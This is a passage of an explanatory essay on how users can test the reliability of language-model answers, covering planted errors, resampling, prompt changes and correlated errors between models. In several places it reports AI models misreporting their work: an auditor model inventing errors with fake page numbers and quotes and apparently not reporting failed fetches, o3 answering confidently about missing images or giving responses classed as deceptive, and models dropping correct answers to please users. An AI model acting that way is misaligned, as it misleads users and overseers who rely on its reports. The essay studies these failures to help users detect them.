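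A model could pass any test of this kind by refusing everything, so the test also needs real questions. The Llama model in the table, one of the best at declining invented terms, also declined real terms more often than most. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) tested the small model that Apple provides on its devices with both kinds of question. The model confidently answered 69.1% of 110 questions with false premises and refused 0.7% of 150 answerable ones. Getting an answer from it is therefore very weak evidence that the question's premise is true, with a likelihood ratio of about 99.3/69.1, or 1.4.

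Invented items also help estimate how a model treats rare real ones. Jung and Gonen compared refusal rates across 64 combinations of model, question type and data set. The rates for invented concepts correlated at 0.755 with those for rare concepts, but only at 0.322 with those for common ones. Invented names are therefore probably a better guide than famous ones to when a model will decline obscure questions. The correlation does not show how often the model is right about rare things when it does answer.

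It is hard to be sure that an invented name is new. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes generating names from the letter patterns of real ones and screening them against registries and web searches, but notes that some could still be in the training data. Users can search for a name before they use it, and they should not publish it afterward. ta3's *AI naletela na vymyslenú chorobu a rozdávala zdravotné rady* (2026), a Slovak news report, describes how Swedish scientists put an invented disease online, with symptoms and scientific texts, and leading chatbots gave health advice about it. Because documents about the disease existed by then, a chatbot that described it may have been repeating them. Web search often helps with names that have no such documents. Jung and Gonen noticed that models with search declined to answer more often, probably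 because the searches found nothing.

### Planted errors

A spectrometer that passes a check in the morning can fail in the afternoon. Franklin's second strategy avoids this problem because the known artifact, such as the spectrum of the oil, appears in the same measurement as the result. Similarly, a user who asks a model to look for mistakes in documents can plant a few in those same documents and check whether the model finds them.

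Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, planted three errors in each of 150 academic papers and gave 60 of them to Gemini 3.0 Pro. In a first run with batches of seven and three papers, the model found 18 of the 30 planted errors. In a later run with 48 papers, it found 4 of 144. It also reported errors that were not in any of the papers, such as a "telepathic squirrel", and gave page numbers and supposed original wording for them.

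Parekh and colleagues attribute the collapse to the size of the job. But the 48 papers went in as six batches of eight, barely more than the batch of seven in which the model had found 15 of 21 errors. Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that the model, which had to fetch the papers from web links, may have failed to do so without reporting it. Either way, the good result on the first run would have given false confidence in the second if planted errors in the second run had not exposed the failure.

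Planted errors can also help estimate how many real errors the model has missed. If the model finds 60% of the planted errors and 12 real ones, there are probably about 12/0.6 = 20 real errors, and it has missed 8. This assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. In the smaller runs, the model found 75% of absurd insertions, such as "dolphin choir" for "supply chain", but only half of the claims whose meaning had been reversed. If the real errors are as hard to find as the reversed claims, there are about 24, and the model has missed 12.

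### How many questions are enough?

Even a perfect score on a short test is compatible with a fairly high error rate. If a model gets a fraction p of such questions wrong, the chance that it gets n in a row right is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, we set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Right answers in a row | Error rate could still be up to (95% confidence) |
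|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

A handy approximation is 3/n. With one error in 20, the limit rises from 14% to about 22%.

The 14% is an upper limit, not the best estimate. If we start by assuming that every error rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, then after 20 right answers out of 20, the chance that the next one is wrong is 1/22, or about 5%. After 300 out of 300, it is 1/302, or about 0.3%.

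These figures assume that the questions are independent. Twenty questions about one well-known chemist are not, because a model trained on a biography of that person may get all of them right. Under Kamitani and Shirakawa's formula for partly dependent evidence, 20 answers with a correlation of 0.1 count as about 7 independent ones, which raises the upper limit to about 35%.

A perfect score is even weaker evidence when a user picks the best of several models. A model that is wrong 10% of the time still has about a 12% chance of getting 20 out of 20. If a user tests five such models, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 48%, so the winner needs a second test with new questions.

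### Right once, wrong the next time

A test that asks each question once also doesn't show whether the model would get it right again. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google examined this in *Humanity's First Exam* with questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam. They wrote new questions to avoid memorization, and 432 of the 544 remain private, according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*.

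The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single tries. But the questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and the same five models got every variant right on every run in an average of 86% of families.

With four runs of each variant, a model must give 16 right answers to pass a family. If it made errors at random 3% of the time, it would pass only 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, of the families. The actual pass rate is much higher, so the errors must be concentrated in a few families. The models are unreliable on those families and dependable on the rest, so an average error rate of 3% doesn't describe either group well.

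These rates don't apply directly to ordinary easy questions. Kelly and colleagues started each family from a question that at least one of five models had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images.

The gap between accuracy on a single try and accuracy on every try also varies greatly between models. In *EarthRecord* (2026), 12 models answered 226 questions about satellite images three times each. Claude Opus 5.5 was right every time on 193 questions, sometimes on 13 and never on 20. GPT-6 Luna was right every time on 42, sometimes on 100 and never on 84. Based on these counts, if Opus 5.5 gets a question right on one pass, it has about a 98% chance of getting it right on another, compared with 64% for Luna. For a model like Luna, a user should ask each test question several times.

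### What a passed test supports

Suppose a user tests a model on 20 real papers and 20 invented ones. On the real papers, it gives 18 right answers and one wrong one, and declines once. On the invented ones, it makes up five answers. How much the user should trust the model's next answer then depends on where the title comes from.

If 90% of the titles the user asks about are real, the model will answer 88% of the questions (0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 25%) and be right on 81% (0.9 × 90%), so about 92% of its answers will be right. If half the titles are invented, it will answer 60% of the questions and be right on 45%, so only 75% of its answers will be right. The model and the test score are the same in both cases. Both percentages are rough because there are so few questions.

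The test result also goes out of date, because a company can change a chatbot's model, hidden instructions or search tool without telling its users. OPERA's timing link similarly shifted after passing two calibrations. Repeating a few of the test questions alongside the new ones would reveal a large change but not a small one.

The test gives the starting odds that a single new claim is correct. In the first case these are 81 to 7, or about 12 to 1, provided that the new question is like the test questions. The odds are the same for every answer of that kind, so the test can't show which of the next 100 answers will be wrong, and finding those takes evidence about each particular claim. For example, if an answer passed a check with a likelihood ratio of 10, its odds would rise to about 116 to 1.

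## What can be learned by changing the prompt or its premises?

A user can test a particular answer by changing the prompt and seeing whether the answer changes as it should. This is Hacking's strategy of intervention. *Microscopes* describes a beginner using it on a cell. The beginner pushes a glass needle through the cell wall, turns a screw and watches lipid ooze out of the tip. Because the beginner knows where the needle went in, seeing the lipid appear there is good evidence that the image shows that part of the cell correctly.

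### Changing the question does not change the world

The needle test works because light passes through the cell and then through the lenses to form the image, so a change in the cell changes the image. Hacking contrasts this with an accurate picture of a cell that someone paints on a screen from earlier study. The painting would stay the same if someone injected the cell afterward. A language model's answer about a cell or a treaty is more like the painting. A user who rewords a question about a treaty changes the model's input but not the treaty.

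In *Intervention and Experiment*, Mikhalevich takes an intervention to be a deliberate, targeted change to the system that the investigator wants to learn about. Rewording the question is therefore an intervention on the model but not on the treaty. Similarly, astronomers can move their telescopes but not the planets they observe.

Mikhalevich argues that a well-controlled study without intervention can give evidence as good as a study with one. In nineteenth-century London, John Snow compared households with different water supplies and worked out that contaminated water spread cholera. Snow did not assign anyone a supply, but the supplies weren't related to differences such as social class, so the comparison was fair. With prompts, control means changing one thing at a time and keeping the model and settings the same. It also means asking the original question several times first, because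 an answer that varies when nothing has changed will probably vary in any other test too.

### When the object is in the prompt

If the claim is about a document, image or dataset that the user supplied, the object is part of the input, so the user can alter it directly, which is much closer to injecting a cell.

Suppose a report describes a trial with 48 participants, and the model's summary repeats that number. The user can change 48 to 84 throughout a copy of the report and ask for a new summary. If the new summary has 84, the model took the figure from the document. If it still has 48, the figure came from somewhere else, perhaps from an account of the trial in the training text. Similarly, if the model reports a strong treatment effect in a dataset, the user can shuffle the column that records which patients recovered and ask again. Shuffling breaks any link between treatment and recovery,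 so if the model still reports the same strong effect, it did not get it from the data.

Deleting the source is a negative control. OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers, and asked its models the questions anyway. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5*, the reasoning model o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a similar test with broken web browsing tools, in which OpenAI classed 61% of o3's responses and 11% of GPT-5's as deceptive.

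GPT-5's successors did worse on missing images. The figures for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 come from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The last column, calculated from the others, shows the most support an answer could give to the view that the model has received an image, assuming the model always answers when the image is there.

| Model | Answered without the image | Highest possible likelihood ratio |
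|---|---|---|
| o3 | 86.7% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5 | 9% | 11 |
| GPT-5.1, lenient format | 34.1% | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.1, strict format | 34.3% | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.2, lenient format | 54% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.2, strict format | 88.8% | 1.1 |

The figures for o3 and GPT-5 count confident or deceptive answers, while those for the later models count any attempt to answer, so the apparent rise from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 may be partly due to the scoring. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were scored the same way, and OpenAI traced part of the rise between them to prompts with strict instructions such as "Only output an integer", which leave no room to report that the image is missing. GPT-5.2 followed the instruction and produced a number. If a user wants to be told about a missing file, it helps to allow answers other than a number. All these models date from 2025, but the test is easy to repeat on a newer one by removing the attachment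 and asking again in a new conversation.

If the model gives the same answer after the user deletes the source from the prompt, it didn't need the source to produce it, so the user can't treat the answer as a reading of the source. The answer may still be right, because the wording of a question often contains clues and a published source may be in the training text. If the answer disappears or changes, the model was probably using the source, though it may have misread it. Deleting the source therefore tests whether the answer depends on it, but the user still has to check the answer against the source for accuracy.

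### Changing the question

For claims about the wider world, the user can change only the question. Software testers have a similar problem when they don't know a program's correct output, but they can check whether its outputs are related as they should be, which is called metamorphic testing. For example, a tester may not know the shortest route between two stations, but knows that the return route should be just as long if no tracks are one-way. Several kinds of changes to a prompt allow the same check, because the user knows how the two answers should be related without knowing either one.

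Rewording a question without changing its meaning should not change the answer. If the answer changes more often than it does when the user repeats the original wording, it depends on the phrasing, which counts against both answers. But the user has to make sure that the meaning hasn't changed. "The largest city" could refer to area or population, and different answers could both be right. Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI*, mention methods that compare answers to several clarified versions of a question to separate what the model doesn't know from what the question leaves unclear. If the answer stays the same after rewording, the user can rule out an accident of phrasing, but not a mistake that the model makes under every phrasing.

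Negating a question should flip the answer. A model that answers yes to both "Was the bridge finished before 1900?" and "Was the bridge finished in 1900 or later?" is wrong once, and may simply tend to answer yes. Two consistent answers are only modest evidence, because random guessing would produce them half the time, so the likelihood ratio against random guessing is at most 2. Asking about more dates makes the test harder to pass by luck. With five cutoff dates, only 6 of the 32 possible patterns of yes and no are consistent, so the ratio could be as high as 32/6, or about 5. However, a model that always answers as if the same wrong date were true will pass every time.

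**Planting a false premise.** If the model has said that a treaty dates from 1887, the user can ask in a new conversation why the signatories waited until 1892. A model that objects and gives 1887 again has at least not changed its answer to suit the user. A model that goes along with 1892 may have had no basis for 1887, or it may have had one and still not corrected the user. OpenAI tested for this with AbstentionBench, a set of questions that a model should decline because they are unanswerable, badly posed or missing information. GPT-5 declined 53% of them and o3 declined 44%. Suppose a model accepts half of false premises when its original answer was right, and all of them when it was wrong. Going along with the premise then only doubles the odds that the original answer was wrong.

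A user can change a quantity in the prompt and check whether the answer changes by the amount they calculate it should. If a model says that a loan costs $500 a year in simple interest, doubling the loan at the same rate should double the cost. An answer that stays at $500 suggests that the model was repeating a familiar example. *Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) cites an earlier study, *GSM-Symbolic*, in which models did worse on school math problems when the numbers were new. This test suits calculations and physical relationships, but it doesn't help with a fact such as a birthday, which doesn't depend on any quantity the user could change.

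**Asking for the opposite case.** A model can argue for almost anything, so the fact that it argued against its own claim is hardly evidence that the claim is false. The argument is useful if it mentions something the user can look up, such as an inspection report that gives a later date for the bridge. It may also make the user more careful, as arguments on both sides did in the experiment by Palod and colleagues.

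**Challenging the answer.** Replying "Are you sure? I think that's wrong" gives the model no new facts, so the model should keep a correct answer. To interpret the result, the user first needs to challenge some answers known to be correct. If the model abandons 40% of those and 60% of wrong answers, abandoning an answer raises the odds that it was wrong by a factor of only 1.5. Hegde cites experiments in which models became less accurate after critiquing and revising their own solutions to math problems without outside help.

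Training affects this test too. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to flatter users less and agree with them less readily. The main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 on OpenAI's measure of this behavior, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o. A model trained this way should keep more of its correct answers when users challenge them, but it may also keep more of its wrong ones. If so, keeping an answer is no better evidence that the answer is correct.

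### Asking the same question again

Resampling changes nothing except the random choices that the program makes. A model that is guessing tends to scatter its answers. Semantic entropy, the method that Farquhar and colleagues used to detect such errors, expresses the scatter as a number. It takes three steps:

1. Ask the question several times, each time in a new conversation.
2. Put answers that mean the same thing into one group. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. "Born in Lyon" implies "born in France" but not the reverse, so these would go into different groups.
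3. Work out the share p of the answers in each group and calculate the entropy:

entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

Suppose a user asks a model ten times where a little-known chemist was born. Six answers mean Lyon, some worded as "Lyon" and others as "She was born in Lyon, France". Three say Grenoble and one says Geneva. The entropy is 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 1.3 bits. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant Lyon, and 3.3 if they named ten different cities. If the answers were not first grouped by meaning, ten differently worded versions of "Lyon" would also score 3.3, and the score would not separate differences in wording from disagreement about the facts.

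The user can choose an entropy threshold by calculating entropy for some questions with known answers and seeing which values right and wrong answers tend to have. For short answers, reading the list is often enough.

The temperature setting also affects how often answers agree. A model might, for example, choose between Lyon and Grenoble with a single token, picking Lyon 60% of the time and Grenoble 40% at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them, which raises Lyon to 69%. At 0.1, Lyon rises to 98%, so ten answers in a row will probably agree, even though the model has no more information about the chemist. Chatbots generally don't let users see or change this setting, so users can't easily tell how much of the agreement is due to it.

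### Errors that come back every time

Resampling can't expose self-consistent errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) used science and trivia questions to study how common these errors are and how hard they are to detect. For each wrong answer, they generated 15 more answers to the same question at a temperature of 0.5, and counted the original as a self-consistent error if all 15 had the same meaning as it did.

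They then tested several detection methods on a mixture of right and wrong answers. The table shows how often each method rated a wrong answer more suspicious than a right one. Chance is 50%. The ranges cover four models and both sets of questions.

| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 82–92% | 36–54% |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 65–86% | 46–63% |
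| The model's own verdict on its answer | 67–85% | 53–75% |

Of these three methods, semantic entropy was the best at detecting errors that vary and mostly the worst at detecting errors that repeat. It did worse than chance in six of the eight comparisons, because right answers sometimes vary and repeated errors hardly do. Tan and colleagues selected errors that did not vary, so a method that measures variation was almost bound to miss them. The other two methods also did worse on these errors, which is more surprising because neither compares repeated answers.

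Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If this pattern continues in today's much stronger models, a growing share of the remaining errors will pass a resampling test.

Suppose a small model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and 10 of these errors are self-consistent. If 90% of its right answers are also self-consistent, then self-consistency has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.25 = 3.6 in favor of an answer being right. A larger model makes the same 10 self-consistent errors but only 5 others, so two thirds of its errors are self-consistent and the ratio falls to 0.9/0.67, or about 1.35. The larger model's answers are more likely to be right, but their self-consistency is weaker evidence that they are.

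Tan and colleagues suggest that self-consistent errors may come from common misconceptions in the training data or from later training, but they did not test this. They also found that such errors often differ between models, so another model may catch some of them.

### Running the reasoning as a program

When a model writes out its reasoning, the user can test the steps as well as the final answer. Checking only the arithmetic can miss many wrong answers. Hegde gave 1,319 problems from the school math set GSM8K to LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023 that solved 28% of them. In about two thirds of the model's failures, every equation in the solution was true.

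In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = 18 dollars. The model wrote 16 × 3 = 48, 48 − 3 = 45, 45 − 4 = 41 and 2 × 41 = 82. Each calculation is correct, but there was no reason to multiply the eggs by the number Janet eats.

Hegde's method finds such mistakes without knowing the right answer:

1. A program replaces the numbers in the solution with the quantities they stand for. Here that gives ((eggs laid × eggs eaten) − eggs eaten − eggs baked) × price.
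2. It changes one quantity and runs the formula again. With a price of $5 instead of $2, the formula gives 205.
3. It puts the changed problem to the model and compares the two results. The model answered 450, so the solution failed the test.

The right answer to the changed problem is 45, so the formula and the model were both wrong. The test relies on the difference between their errors.

To test whether the formulas are informative, Hegde checked whether those from 1,500 other solutions gave the true answers to the changed problems. They did 77.9% of the time when the solution was correct and 7.2% of the time when it was wrong. But a user who doesn't know the true answer can compare the formula only with the model's next response.

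That comparison was possible for 847 of the 1,319 problems. The others either had no number that the program could safely change or had an unreadable model solution. The test was passed by 54.5% of the correct solutions and 16.4% of the wrong ones (95 of 579). A pass raised the probability that a solution was correct from 31.6% to 60.6%, and a failure lowered it to 20.1%.

A wrong solution passes when the model makes the same mistake twice. If the model had again multiplied the eggs laid by the eggs eaten, it would have answered 205 and matched the formula. Hegde warns that the test would work less well on a model whose errors are more systematic. Correct solutions often failed because the model got only 28.6% of the changed problems right. A stronger model should cause fewer of these false alarms, but Hegde didn't test one.

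### Does a pass or a failure count for more?

In Hegde's experiment, a pass was stronger evidence than a failure. A correct solution was 3.3 times as likely as a wrong one to pass, while a wrong solution was only 1.8 times as likely as a correct one to fail. Whether this holds for other tests depends on two numbers. If t is the share of true claims that pass and f is the share of false claims that pass, then:

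strength of a pass = t / f

strength of a failure = (1 − f) / (1 − t)

If true claims pass a test at rate t and false claims pass at a lower rate f, a failure is stronger evidence than a pass when t + f is greater than 1. In Hegde's experiment, the sum was about 0.71 (0.545 + 0.164), so a pass was stronger evidence than a failure. The sum was low because the model was so erratic that even correct solutions often failed.

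More capable models tend to repeat their correct answers, which makes t high, and self-consistent errors keep f well above zero. Kalai and colleagues' check on SimpleQA, where a model answers twice and abstains if the answers conflict, lets us estimate both numbers for four models. The ratios here are calculated from their rounded percentages:

| Model | Right answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Strength of a pass | Strength of a failure |
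|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 32% | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 32% | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 73% | 32% | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92% | 67% | 1.4 | 4.1 |

For all four models, an unstable answer is stronger evidence of error than a stable answer is of accuracy. The difference is largest for Claude Opus 4.5, which had already declined a third of the questions and so probably left out many of its less stable guesses.

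Suppose an answer starts with 12 to 1 odds of being correct, or 92%, and the model behaves like Claude Opus 4.5. If the answer stays the same when the user asks again, the probability that it is correct rises to about 94%. If the answer changes, the probability that the first one was correct falls to about 74%. Repeating a question is therefore more useful for finding answers to look up than for confirming the rest.

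It is also risky to replace a suspicious answer with the model's next attempt. In another part of Hegde's study, a program flagged 540 solutions as suspicious based on their equations and wording, and the model tried those problems again. Of the 473 flagged solutions that were wrong, the second attempt corrected 58. Of the 67 that were right, it spoiled 50. At those rates, replacing every flagged solution helps only if more than 86% of them are wrong:

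required share wrong = share of right solutions spoiled / (share of wrong solutions corrected + share of right solutions spoiled) = 74.6 / (12.3 + 74.6)

The program's flags were 87.6% accurate, so the second attempts produced a net gain of only eight correct answers. A stronger model would probably correct more of its errors and change fewer right answers to wrong ones, but the user still couldn't tell from a changed answer which version is right.

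## When does agreement between models count as independent confirmation?

A user who can't tell whether a model's answer is right could ask another model. If the second model gives the same answer, this looks like Hacking's strategy of independent confirmation. But the agreement is weaker evidence if both models would have made the same mistake.

### Different instruments, different errors

Hacking argued that different kinds of microscope are unlikely to produce the same false dots in cells. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that we need a theory of light and of microscopes to know that the instruments are different, but holds that the argument still works because different instruments have different systematic errors.

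Biologists and philosophers call a result robust if different methods agree on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Biology*, methods can be independent because they rely on different physical processes or because scientists use different theoretical assumptions to interpret their results. Usually both are true. In the early twentieth century, for example, the physicist Jean Perrin compared thirteen ways of determining Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a mole of a substance, and they agreed on about 6 × 10²³. An error in any one method could have shifted its result by almost any amount, so thirteen faulty methods would have been very unlikely to agree.

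Two language models from different companies are much less independent of each other than Perrin's methods were. Both models predict the next token and learned from large parts of the same public internet, and their developers adjusted them toward answers that people like.

### The mesosome

In the 1950s, electron microscopists noticed pockets of folded membrane inside bacteria, which they later named mesosomes. For more than 20 years, many biologists took them for real parts of the cell and suggested functions for them, such as building cell walls or copying DNA. The evidence came entirely from electron microscopes, which need a vacuum, so the cells required a lot of preparation. Microscopists usually fixed the cells with osmium tetroxide. Some then embedded the cells in resin and cut them into thin slices, while others froze them quickly and fractured them along their membranes. Mesosomes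 appeared under a variety of conditions.

Around 1967 Nanne Nanninga began to freeze and fracture *Bacillus subtilis* cells without fixing them first, and found no mesosomes. Fixing the cells with osmium tetroxide before freezing brought the mesosomes back. In the memoir *Molecular Cytology of 'Little Animals'*, Nanninga recalls that conference audiences reacted with disbelief and sometimes open hostility. Theory may have been one reason for this resistance. According to *The Bacterial Nucleoid*, a colleague's recollections, the director of their laboratory had often seen mesosomes touching the cell's DNA, which fitted a model in which bacteria separate their DNA by attaching it to the membrane.

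By the mid-1980s, most microbiologists had concluded that mesosomes form when the fixative damages cell membranes. Similar folds appear in bacteria that antibiotics have damaged. Slicing and fracturing open a cell in quite different ways, but when microscopists used both on fixed cells, agreement between the results could not show whether mesosomes exist in living cells, because the error came from the fixation that both methods shared.

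Philosophers draw different conclusions about robustness from the episode. Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that it counts against robustness, because microscopists had spent 15 years treating results from a variety of techniques as support for the mesosome, and then decided that those techniques had created it. In his view, they did not use robustness to choose between conflicting observations, and they judged experiments circularly, by whether they gave the expected results.

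Culp (1994), in *Defending Robustness*, replied that a fuller reading of the research literature supports the opposite conclusion. Once biologists had tried enough methods, the more robust body of data showed no mesosomes, and they were right to accept it. Hudson (1999), in *Mesosomes*, denies that microscopists relied much on robustness. If they had, Hudson argues, they would never have believed in mesosomes. Instead they used what Hudson calls reliable process reasoning. They trusted the images as long as they had reason to think that the preparation preserved the cell, and stopped when experiments showed that the fixative damages membranes.

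Culp's account requires a way to tell which of two conflicting bodies of evidence is more robust, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has come up with a measure of robustness. Hudson's account fits Nanninga's experiment better, since that experiment changed one step, fixation, and the mesosomes appeared or disappeared with it. But the unfixed cells were informative because they had skipped the suspect step, so independence from that step mattered even if the number of methods didn't. With language models, too, asking what two sources have in common is more useful than counting them.

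### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models share mistakes on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice exam questions. Models agree whenever they are both right, so the researchers took only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On HELM, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if each had picked a wrong option at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%.

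When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they were more accurate overall, even if they came from different companies. In a statistical model fitted to the HELM data, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, compared with about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company adds only about 2 percentage points. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

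Some of this agreement doesn't require the models to have anything special in common. One wrong option is often more tempting than the others, and independent people would also choose it more than a third of the time. The answer key can also be wrong, as experts found with many physics questions. Good models are then marked wrong together for giving the right answer, which may partly explain why accurate models agree more.

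Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for tempting options. They gave 38 models ten sets of test questions and looked at how often each pair gave the same wrong answer, out of all the cases where at least one of the two was wrong. They then worked out how often this would happen if the pair erred independently, using the other 36 models to estimate how strongly the wrong answers to each question attract models. They expressed the excess as

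κ = (observed rate − expected rate) / (1 − expected rate)

which is zero if a pair shares no more errors than expected.

To see whether less similar models share fewer errors, they also measured how differently the models write. If two texts have patterns in common, a compression program can make them smaller together than separately. With C for the compressed size, the distance between texts x and y is

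distance = (C(x and y together) − smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / larger of C(x) and C(y)

If one text compresses to 1,000 bytes, the other to 1,200 and both together to 1,700, the compression distance between them is 700/1,200, or about 0.58. After a correction for the mix of characters in each text, κ averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different ones. Pairs of models that wrote very differently therefore had about half as many excess shared errors. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning made almost no difference.

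Shared errors were also common in a test of Colombian law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 305 questions with four options each, without web access. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper does not explain how this average was calculated. If it is the share of models with wrong answers that chose the most popular wrong option, two of those models picked at random would agree less often, perhaps 77% of the time.

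Forecasts show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) for the probability of "yes" on 568 since-settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77. By Kamitani and Shirakawa's formula for partly dependent evidence, three forecasts with that correlation count as about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters. At 0.2, three forecasts would count as about 2.1 independent ones.

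The figure of 0.77 probably exaggerates how alike the models' mistakes are, because all the forecasters' errors on a question are measured against the same outcome. If three people who know nothing all answer 50% to every question, their errors have a correlation of 1, although none of them copied the others. But the models also shared a bias, since all three overestimated the chance of "yes". Spiro suggested overlapping training text, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture as possible causes, but did not test them.

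### What a second model's agreement is worth

The likelihood ratio of agreement depends on three probabilities:

likelihood ratio = P(second right, if first right) / (P(second wrong, if first wrong) × P(same wrong answer, if both wrong))

Suppose two models each get 20% of four-option questions wrong. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, the ratio is 0.8/(0.2 × 1/3) = 12. Now suppose instead that the second model errs 60% of the time when the first does, and that it then gives the same wrong answer 87% of the time, as in the law test. The second model must then be right 90% of the time when the first is right, to keep its overall accuracy at 80%. The ratio falls to 0.9/(0.6 × 0.87), or about 1.7. For 1,000 questions, the results are as follows:

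| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 640 | 720 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 13 | 104 |
| Different answers | 347 | 176 |
| Share of agreed answers that are false | 2% | 13% |

The 60% in this example is an assumption, unrelated to the 60% that Kim and Garg's team measured on HELM. If wrong answers matched 77% of the time instead of 87%, about 11% of the agreed answers would be false. Either way, a user who assumes independence will think that agreement has cut the risk of error from 20% to 2%, when it has cut it by only about a third to a half.

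When the two models disagree, the first model's answer is right only about 46% of the time in both columns, whether or not their errors are correlated. But when their errors are correlated, the models disagree on only 96 of the 200 questions that the first model gets wrong, compared with 187 when their errors are independent. Those 96 may still include self-consistent errors that resampling the first model would miss.

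### A vote of fifteen models

Asking more models and taking the most common answer doesn't solve the problem. In the Colombian law test, a majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%.

The 15 models had an average accuracy of about 75%. If their errors had been independent, more than half of them would have been right on about 98% of the questions, so a vote would have been very accurate even with the weaker models included. But the models tended to be right or wrong on the same questions. All 15 were right on 31% of the questions, compared with about 1% if their errors had been independent.

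Manrique and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that majority voting does not help. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models, so it would have helped a user who did not know which model to choose, although a user who already knew that Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best would have done worse by following the vote.

They also point out that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. This is no evidence for their conclusion that the models collectively know the answer even though a vote can't recover it. If 15 people each guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵).

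The questions that nearly all the models missed show that a shared error can come from the question itself. Some referred to a government resolution that the prompt did not include. One had the option "thirty percent (10%)". For two others, the right answer was "both" or "none", and the models chose a more concrete option. If a user forgets to attach a document and asks five models about it, all five could give the same wrong answer.

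### Why invented titles scatter

Agreement seems to work much better for citations. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten mostly small or mid-sized models for references in four fields, without retrieval, and searched three scholarly databases for the resulting 69,557 citations. Titles that only one model named were real 16.5% of the time, compared with 87.4% for titles that two models named and 95.6% for titles that three or more named.

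Naser describes this as 5.8 times better than trusting a single model's output, but the 16.5% is not the accuracy of a single model's output. It covers only the titles that one model named and the other nine didn't, which excludes most of the well-known works that a single model gets right. Of all 69,557 citations, 58% matched a real work, ranging from 43% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for GPT-5-mini. Someone who uses GPT-5-mini would therefore go from 89% to about 96% by requiring three models to agree.

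Misquotation also lowers the baseline, because a slightly wrong title counts as a separate one. More than half of the citations that failed the test were close to a real work. A model with web search judged 71 of a sample of 75 such near matches to be genuine.

The 95.6% may be too high for models that answer from memory. In some prompts, Naser gave the models a list of real papers and told them to choose five. When the models had to remember papers, 74% of citations to recent work and 55% of citations to classic work failed the test. The failure rate over all citations was 42%, lower than either, so the total presumably includes choices from the lists. If the agreement figures include them too, some of the agreement arose because the models were choosing from the same list.

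Even with these corrections, there is a good reason to expect agreement to count for more with titles than with multiple-choice answers. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong options, and one of them may be written to look right. A title can be wrong in a huge number of ways. If a share w of models' errors falls on each possible wrong answer, the chance that two independent errors match is

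P(same wrong answer) = Σ w²

For three equally likely options this is 1/3, and for 1,000 equally likely invented titles it is 1/1,000. The next table uses the earlier formula, again with both models right 80% of the time. The last column assumes that the second model errs 60% of the time when the first one does.

| Kind of question | Same wrong answer when both err | Ratio, independent errors | Ratio, correlated errors |
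|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 100% | 4 | 1.5 |
| Four options, one very tempting | 87% | 4.6 | 1.7 |
| Four options, equally tempting | 33% | 12 | 4.5 |
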